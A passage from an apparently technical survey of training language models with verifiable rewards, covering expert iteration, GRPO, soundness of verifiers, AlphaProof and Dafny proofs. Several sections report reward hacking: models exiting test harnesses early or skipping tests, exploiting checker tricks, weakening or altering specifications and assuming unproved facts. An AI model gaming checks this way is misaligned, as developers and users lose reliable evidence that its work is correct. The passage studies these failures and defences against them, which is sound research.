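Adding honest transcripts from another source can broaden what the model learns, provided they are for inputs like those it will be given. From the sixth round on, Lin and colleagues added about 104,000 proofs from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. In a direct comparison, this raised the success rate on undergraduate textbook problems from 13.3% to 15.6% but lowered it on miniF2F from 56.6% to 54.1%, and they kept the proofs to make the prover more general. For a self-proving model with a known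 input distribution μ, honest transcripts for inputs from μ are the safer addition.

### Lost variety and unsolved inputs

A model can improve in every round and still write a narrower range of proofs. In the three-proof example, perfect training on unlimited attempts keeps the valid proofs in the ratio 3 to 2. But if the learner keeps only one attempt and trains until the model always reproduces it, the other valid proof disappears and never returns to the training data. The reward doesn't prevent this because, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model earns the same expected reward whether it repeats one accepted output or spreads its probability over all of them.

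Lost variety makes retries less useful and leaves later rounds fewer new proofs to learn from, though it does not by itself lower Verifiability. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) measured one round of expert iteration on a set of Lean theorems. With ordinary cross-entropy, the share of theorems proved within 16 attempts rose from 30.0% to 40.3%, but the share proved within about 4,000 attempts rose only from 55.55% to 58.55%. Most of the gain came from more reliably proving theorems that the earlier model could already prove with enough attempts. A variant of the loss that limits the model's confidence did slightly better at about 4,000 attempts, rising from 56.5% to 60.05%.

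This narrowing doesn't always happen. Goedel-Prover led the prover that started its first round by 7.6 percentage points with 32 attempts and by 7.8 with 3,200. When Lin and colleagues trained it further with the policy gradient method GRPO, it gained 3.0 points with 32 attempts but only 0.4 with 3,200. The model also began to overuse "try", a command that lets a proof continue even if a tactic fails, using it an average of 5.2 times per proof, up from 1.5.

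Easy inputs can also crowd out hard ones. Chaudhry sampled 192 attempts on each of 100 problems and kept every distinct correct one. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept attempts, or 7.5%. Keeping one correct attempt per problem, as Lin and colleagues did, avoids this imbalance. Chaudhry suggests that a limit per problem might help but did not test it.

Neither remedy helps with inputs that the model never solves. In Chaudhry's experiment, five problems had no correct attempt. After nine rounds, Goedel-Prover's training data still had no proof for about 78% of the statements in Lean Workbook. Some of these statements may be too hard, while others may be false because they were mistranslated. *MPS-Prover* therefore has the model attempt disproofs as well as proofs.

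The wording of a statement can matter too. Lin and colleagues give two translations of a problem about even functions. The prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on the translation that states the condition f(−x) = f(x) directly, but in none of 16 on the one that first defines a new term for it. Training on both translation styles improved the average result slightly.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) makes more use of failures by having the model revise its last failed proof until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out. The successful repairs become training examples, balanced with problems the model solved on the first attempt. New repairs have to be collected each round, because a better prover makes different mistakes. For tasks such as GCDs, a simpler option is to run the honest prover on only the inputs where all K attempts failed and add its transcripts to the next batch.

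### Filtering compared with policy gradient

Chaudhry compared filtering with GRPO on a four-billion-parameter language model. In each problem, the model had to find the integer produced by a series of operations, such as keeping the multiples of 7 in a range and then tripling them. The checker compared the model's answer with the known one and did not require a proof.

Both methods had 19,200 attempts on the same 100 problems. The filtering method sampled all of them from the untrained model and then trained on the correct ones. GRPO sampled new attempts from the current model at each of its 300 steps. Before training, the model answered 67.3% of test problems correctly.

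| Training problems | Filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |

The comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts but not the same total computation. Filtering trained on almost four times as many tokens as GRPO on the easy problems and about 30% fewer on the mixed ones. Chaudhry also searched for good settings for filtering but not for GRPO, so poor tuning of filtering is unlikely to explain the gap.

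Stale attempts explain part of GRPO's lead. On a smaller set of 73 problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of expert iteration recovered 3.2 of them. This gain is uncertain, since testing the same model on another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining gap could come from GRPO's more frequent sampling, its use of failed attempts, or other differences such as a higher learning rate. The results cover only one model and one type of problem.

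Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) had more success with filtering. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, they found that training only on accepted attempts was competitive with GRPO. According to Chaudhry, their method sampled from the current model at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems, so it did not depend on a small, increasingly outdated batch.

RLVF is closer to the method of Xiong and colleagues, because it learns only from accepted attempts and always samples from the current model. Their result suggests that ignoring rejected attempts need not hurt training much. The two studies support using short rounds when V takes little compute to run. When sampling and checking take a lot of compute, as with Lean, longer rounds may still be the better use of a fixed budget.

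## Verifiable rewards in the training of large language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts, each scored by a program rather than a learned reward model. The name comes from Tülu 3, a family of open language models that Lambert and colleagues released in November 2024. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1, trained it on example responses and then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finished with RLVR. Their reward programs checked final answers to mathematics problems against known answers and tested whether responses followed instructions such as a minimum length.

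### What RLVR adds to RLVF

The basic loop is the one in Algorithm 2: sample an attempt, run the checker, and make accepted attempts more likely. Paradise lists what Tülu 3 added to it:

- A penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the starting model.
- A second network, the value network, predicts the reward and serves as a baseline. It starts from the parameters of a reward model, which predicts people's preferences.
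- The learner rescales the advantages (rewards minus baselines) in each batch.
- Responses that never reach an end token receive a penalty.
- The learner reshuffles the training questions.
- The model's parameters are spread over many processors, and some processors generate new attempts while others train on earlier ones.

Because of the last change, some attempts come from slightly outdated parameters, whereas the gradient lemma assumes they come from the current model. According to Paradise, the eight-billion-parameter model did better on two mathematics benchmarks and one instruction-following benchmark than with training on preference pairs alone.

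The penalty changes the goal of training. For a single input, let π₀(o) be the probability that the starting model writes output o, and π(o) the probability after training. The learner maximises

E[ reward ] − κ · E[ log( π(o) / π₀(o) ) ],

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones. The best possible policy then multiplies the probability of every accepted output by e^(1/κ) and rescales all probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the starting model's acceptance probability is p₀, the new one is

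p₀ · e^(1/κ) / ( p₀ · e^(1/κ) + 1 − p₀ ).

With κ = 0.1, an acceptance probability of 0.1 rises to 0.9996, but one of 10⁻⁶ rises only to about 0.02. The penalty therefore limits the model most on the inputs that are hardest for it. It also keeps accepted outputs in the same proportions as in the starting model, which preserves their variety but also the fraction of them that are wrong.

### GRPO's group baseline

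Tülu 3 used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs a value network. GRPO, described earlier, does not need one because it compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each rejected one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. RLVF would instead give each accepted attempt a weight of 1 and each rejected one a weight of 0.

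If the checker accepts all eight, GRPO makes no update because every reward equals the mean. RLVF would still take eight steps, but they cancel on average if the model always solves that input.

GRPO also limits how far a token's probability moves while the learner reuses a batch. It divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and stops rewarding an increase once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 0.5 gets no further upward push above 0.6 if its advantage is positive, and no further downward push below 0.4 if its advantage is negative. This guards against stale attempts, which also affect long rounds of expert iteration.

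*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of GRPO that divides the sum for each attempt by the number of tokens in that attempt. Each token in a 36-token annotated GCD proof then gets a quarter as much weight as each token in a nine-token bare proof with the same advantage. Long rejected attempts also get a smaller penalty per token than short ones, so training does less to discourage long failures. RLVF adds up the gradients without dividing by length, as the gradient of Verifiability requires.

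### Did RLVR come from RLVF?

Amit and colleagues write that RLVR "implements RLVF by adding KL regularization", meaning a penalty for drifting from the initial model. They list RLVR as subsequent work, which fits the dates, since their preprint appeared in May 2024, six months before Tülu 3. Their statement describes the algorithm fairly, because RLVF becomes RLVR when the verifier sends no queries, acceptance earns a reward of 1, and the penalty and a baseline are added.

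It is weaker as a claim about the idea's origin. Lambert and colleagues relate RLVR to methods that bootstrap reasoning from correct answers, such as STaR from 2022, and to reinforcement learning on the results of running code. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, also trace the practice of rewarding programs that pass unit tests to 2022. The update is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, so neither group invented policy gradient training with rewards assigned by a program.

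Amit and colleagues contributed the setting, in which a provably sound verifier may ask questions over several rounds, and a lemma connecting the update to Verifiability. Lambert and colleagues contributed the name and a tested recipe for large models. Most later work adopted the recipe without the soundness proof. Paradise, one of the inventors of RLVF, writes in his slides that the verifiers in this line of work have "rarely been provably sound".

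### Stored answers

Chen and colleagues define RLVR as training with a rule-based verifier that compares each output with a reference solution. For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the stored answer. This works well on the training questions, because the verifier never accepts a wrong answer if the stored answer is right and the comparison is exact.

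When a user asks a new question, the checker can't run because there is no stored answer, so the user can rely only on the model's average accuracy. The GCD verifier, by contrast, needs only the two integers, the claimed answer and the coefficients, so a user can run the same program that the learner ran.

Relying on stored answers also limits training to questions whose answers are already known. With a sound verifier V, the learner can train on any number of fresh inputs, and the same is true of some RLVR checkers. For example, a program that counts words can check whether any response has at least 400 of them, as reliably for a user as in training. Whether stored answers are needed therefore depends on the checker, and a single RLVR model may have trained with both kinds.

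Comparing a model's final answer with a stored one does not check the model's reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read a model's reasoning on questions, drawn from two mathematics benchmarks, that it answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. On 2 of 31 such questions before RLVR and 4 of 31 after, the model reached the correct final answer at least once but never with correct reasoning. The samples are too small to show that training made this worse, but they show that checking only final answers rewards some faulty reasoning.

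Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could check its own answers when no stored answers are available. They asked models to judge solutions written by another language model. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training to solve problems | After training to judge solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
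| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on problem solving barely improved the smallest model's ability to judge solutions, and it made the mid-sized one worse at judging. Training on judgement improved all three models' judging and, surprisingly, left them about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them. The best judge was still wrong about 30% of the time. These were small models, and larger ones may judge better, but accuracy measured on solutions from one source doesn't limit what another prover could get accepted.

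### What soundness guarantees during training

If V is sound, it is sound against every prover, including any model that training produces, so wrong answers contribute at most s to the average reward. Any reward above s must come from correct answers, however long training runs.

An informal checker has no such limit. As with the learned verifiers discussed earlier, its error rate may be low on the starting model's outputs but rise once training changes those outputs.

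An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. On a hard input, suppose the starting model gives a correct, acceptable answer with probability 0.1% and a wrong answer otherwise. Two checkers each accept about 1% of the wrong answers:

- The informal checker always accepts wrong answers that use a certain trick, and the model uses that trick in 1% of its attempts.
- The sound verifier has s = 0.01 and accepts every wrong answer with probability 1%, depending on its own fresh coin tosses.

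The two were indistinguishable in a test on the starting model. The next step is to train the model to the best policy under the penalty formula with κ = 0.1.

| Share of attempts | Before training | After training on the informal checker | After training on the sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1% | 9.1% | 95.2% |
| Wrong | 99.9% | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Wrong and accepted | 1.0% | 90.5% | 0.05% |

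Among the attempts the informal checker accepted, the trick was ten times as common as a correct answer. Training preserved that ratio while making acceptance almost certain. Every wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.01 under the sound verifier, so the model gains little by learning a trick.

Real training runs have produced this failure. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model learning to program, with unit tests as its reward, found two shortcuts. It made the program exit with a success code before all the tests had run, and it raised an exception that caused the test framework to skip tests. Both shortcuts worked regardless of the programming problem, so they were easier to learn than how to write correct programs.

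Soundness doesn't protect against errors outside the proof, such as the overflow in the 16-bit GCD program. Paradise lists a weaker notion, average-case soundness, as future work, and leaves open whether training against such a verifier would be useful or would lead the model to exploit it. The example above suggests that the answer depends on whether the average covers the outputs that training will produce.

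### AlphaProof

Among large-scale systems, theorem provers come closest to self-proving models. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, writes proofs in Lean, whose core program serves as the verifier V. A language model proposes tactics, and a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero explores the results.

AlphaProof's training followed the order that Amit and colleagues recommend. The language model first learned from general text and code and then imitated human-written Lean proofs, which is a form of Transcript Learning. Reinforcement learning came next, on about 80 million formal statements that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. A mistranslated statement could still be useful, because Lean checks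 only the formal version.

AlphaProof continued to learn while attempting the hardest problems. It generated many variations of each problem, some of them easier, and trained on those until it could prove the original. This is one way to avoid the cold start on a single input.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they reached a silver-medal score. The computation took days, much longer than contestants are given, and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

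### Training on a program verifier

Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to software. A program verifier, such as the one for the programming language Dafny, takes a program and a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee for all inputs. It breaks the check that the program meets the specification into proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver usually needs annotations, such as a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop.

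This fits the definition of a self-proving model well. The input is the specification, the answer is the program, and the annotations are the proof. V sends no queries in the formal sense, although in training the model may run the verifier up to a fixed number of times and use the error messages to revise its work.

Ma and colleagues use GRPO, but they replace the single accept-or-reject bit with a graded reward. They sort obligations into five categories, including postconditions (what must be true when the program ends) and loop invariants. Let N be the number of obligations in a category, fixed before the attempt starts, and e the number that fail. The category's score is (N − e)/N, or zero if e exceeds N. The obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average of these scores.

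Suppose the task is to add annotations to a correct program. Loop invariants then have weight 1 and postconditions weight 0.5. If the problem has four obligations about invariants and two postconditions, and an attempt fails one of each, then

Ω = (1 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

Fixing N in advance stops the model from raising its score with trivial obligations. For example, the invariant "true" always holds but adds nothing to the score. When a human-written proof is available, its annotations serve as hidden tests of whether the model's annotations establish the same intermediate facts.

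The final score adds a bonus of 2 for a complete proof and subtracts penalties for cheating:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

The gap between 1 and 2 reduces the danger of partial credit. When each GCD check earned a third of a point, a model could easily collect partial credit by always answering 1. That answer still earns a reward, but the bonus for complete proofs makes finishing the proof worth much more.

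Both forms of cheating work because the model submits the specification, the program and the annotations in one file. In an interactive proof, V holds its own copy of the input, which the prover can't change. The audit by Ma and colleagues restores this condition by comparing the submitted specification with the original. It also rejects commands that tell the solver to assume a fact without proof. These checks belong to V because without them the Dafny verifier is not a sound verifier for the user's question.

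Ma and colleagues first train a model only to write annotations, then freeze it. They train a second model to write programs together with their proofs, and the frozen model rewrites the annotations in each submission. The second model receives the higher of the scores for the original and rewritten versions, so a poor rewrite does not lower its score.

On held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the share of specifications for which the system produced a verified program was as follows:

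| Training | Verified programs |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with an accept-or-reject reward | 71.0% |
| Graded reward, without the specialist | 88.7% |
| Graded reward, with the specialist | 93.5% |

All five percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 62, which suggests a test set of about that size. If so, the graded reward with the specialist led to 14 more solved problems than the accept-or-reject reward, a large difference even for a small test.

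The accept-or-reject reward is the closest to RLVF, and it gained only about five points. On many problems nearly every attempt failed, and the one-bit reward couldn't distinguish an almost complete proof from a program that didn't compile. Imitation did worse than no training. Transcripts help most when the model can't yet write proofs, and here it already could. Copying other people's proofs may have made the model worse at what it already did well, though the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

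### When the specification misses the task

One of the examples from Ma and colleagues is a program that searches an array for a value x and returns a position i. Its specification has three clauses:

1. i lies between 0 and the length of the array.
2. If i is less than the length, the entry at position i is x.
3. No entry before position i is x.

A result equal to the array's length means that x isn't in the array. If the author forgets the third clause of the specification, a program that always returns the length satisfies the other two without reading any entry. V correctly accepts this program because it meets the specification. V's soundness error is zero with respect to the formal statement, but V can't detect that this program doesn't do what the author wanted.

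Reinforcement learning makes such gaps in a specification more serious. A person writing the search would probably write a correct one even with the clause missing, but a learner gets full reward for the empty program, which is easier to write and to prove. Ma and colleagues cite other studies in which models that write both the specification and the code produce specifications too weak to be useful. Freezing the specification prevents the model from weakening it, but the person who wrote it may still have left something out.

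The second collection, SWE-Proof, shows how much harder specifications become outside textbooks. For each of a set of real problems reported in Python projects, it has a separate Python program that models the required behaviour and comes with a specification. The median length is 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench, with eight postconditions instead of two.

After training, the system verified 100% of the held-out SWE-Proof programs, up from 56.3%. When it also had to change the project's actual code, its changes passed the project's own tests in 72.5% of cases, up from 59.6%. The two results come from different tasks, so the gap between 100% and 72.5% doesn't measure errors in the specifications. It does show why a proof about a model of the software shouldn't count as a proof about the software itself.

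Before training, an author can test the specification by trying to satisfy it with deliberately bad programs, such as ones that return a constant. After training, a sample of accepted programs is worth reading, especially any that are much shorter than expected. Neither step gives a guarantee, since V can check only what the specification states.

### Does RLVR add abilities?

Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compared the pass@k of several model families before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

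The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

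A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a starting model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and training makes it solve 80% of problems every time and the rest never. The starting model solves 2% of problems with one attempt and about 92% with 128, passing the trained model's 80% at around 80 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning the trained model produced, which suggests that RLVR had made existing reasoning more likely rather than creating new reasoning. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

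Critics have questioned both the measure and the length of training. With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common benchmark, are integers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read solutions to hard problems and also reported results on programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test. Wen and colleagues (2025) instead counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. However, they used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on an unsound checker.

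*ProRL* (2025) reports that training a small model for much longer, over more than 2,000 steps and a wide range of tasks, let it solve problems that its starting version failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training tasks into a curriculum can also give a model abilities its base model lacks.

These findings are less contradictory than the titles suggest. A model that never solves a problem in 1,000 attempts may still have a one in 100,000 chance of solving it, and training on related problems can raise that chance even if the model never solves the problem during training. Yue and colleagues' results describe the training runs available in early 2025 and don't show that reinforcement learning can't do more. They name longer training and better exploration as ways forward. The more defensible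 reading is that new abilities require either outside demonstrations or easier problems that lead up to them, and that short training runs on a fixed set of questions provide neither.

On either view, a self-proving model that starts with few accepted proofs should be trained first by imitation or on easier inputs, and then with RLVF once V accepts some attempts on most inputs.

A sound verifier also makes pass@k more relevant to users. A stored-answer checker can't identify which of 128 attempts at a new question is correct. With V, the user can generate all 128 and keep one that V accepts, provided s is small enough for that many tries. Users can then benefit from the starting model's advantage at large k, though this takes more computation. A developer whose users can retry should therefore compare the models at the number of attempts those users can run, not only at one.

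### One prover for many verifiers

Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each verifier, so they propose, as a natural next step, a single model that proves its answers to many verifiers. In Paradise's version of this goal, one model P_θ receives the verifier V as part of its input and works for every V in some restricted class.

This is easy for a short list of verifiers, since one can train a model for each and pick the right one by name. The problem is interesting when the class is large and users supply verifiers that were not used in training. The model would then have to work out from V's code what V would accept.

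Theorem provers achieve part of this by encoding the task in the statement to be proved. Lean's core program stays the same whether the statement is about prime numbers or sorting, so a single model can serve many tasks with one V. Program verifiers similarly encode the task in the specification.

A special-purpose verifier, such as the one for GCDs, can fit inside a general one, such as Lean. Suppose someone proves in Lean that if a positive y divides x₀ and x₁ and equals z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, then y is their GCD. To prove that GCD(212, 159) = 53, a model then only needs to cite this theorem and supply the coefficients 1 and −1, and Lean checks the arithmetic. The proof is almost as short as before, and Lean has also checked the soundness argument for the GCD verifier. Paradise lists specialised languages based on Lean, joint work with Thomas Bourgeat, among his current projects.

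This approach leaves out verifiers that send random queries. Lean checks a finished proof, so it doesn't use interaction to reduce the work of checking long computations. A model that can write Lean proofs has learned one proof language, which is a smaller achievement than reading an unfamiliar protocol and replying correctly in each round.

Ma and colleagues found some evidence of transfer between verifiers. They tested their trained models, without further changes, on Rust programs checked by a tool called Verus. The models did better than before this training, even though it had included neither Rust nor Verus. However, the three systems work on similar principles and all use specifications and loop invariants, so this is evidence only of transfer between closely related systems.

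Sharing a prover among verifiers does not affect soundness, but it makes Verifiability an average over verifiers as well as inputs. A model that averages 95% over 100 equally common verifiers could fail completely on five of them. A developer should report Verifiability for each verifier separately and keep some verifiers out of training, since only those show whether the model can prove its answers to a verifier it has not seen.
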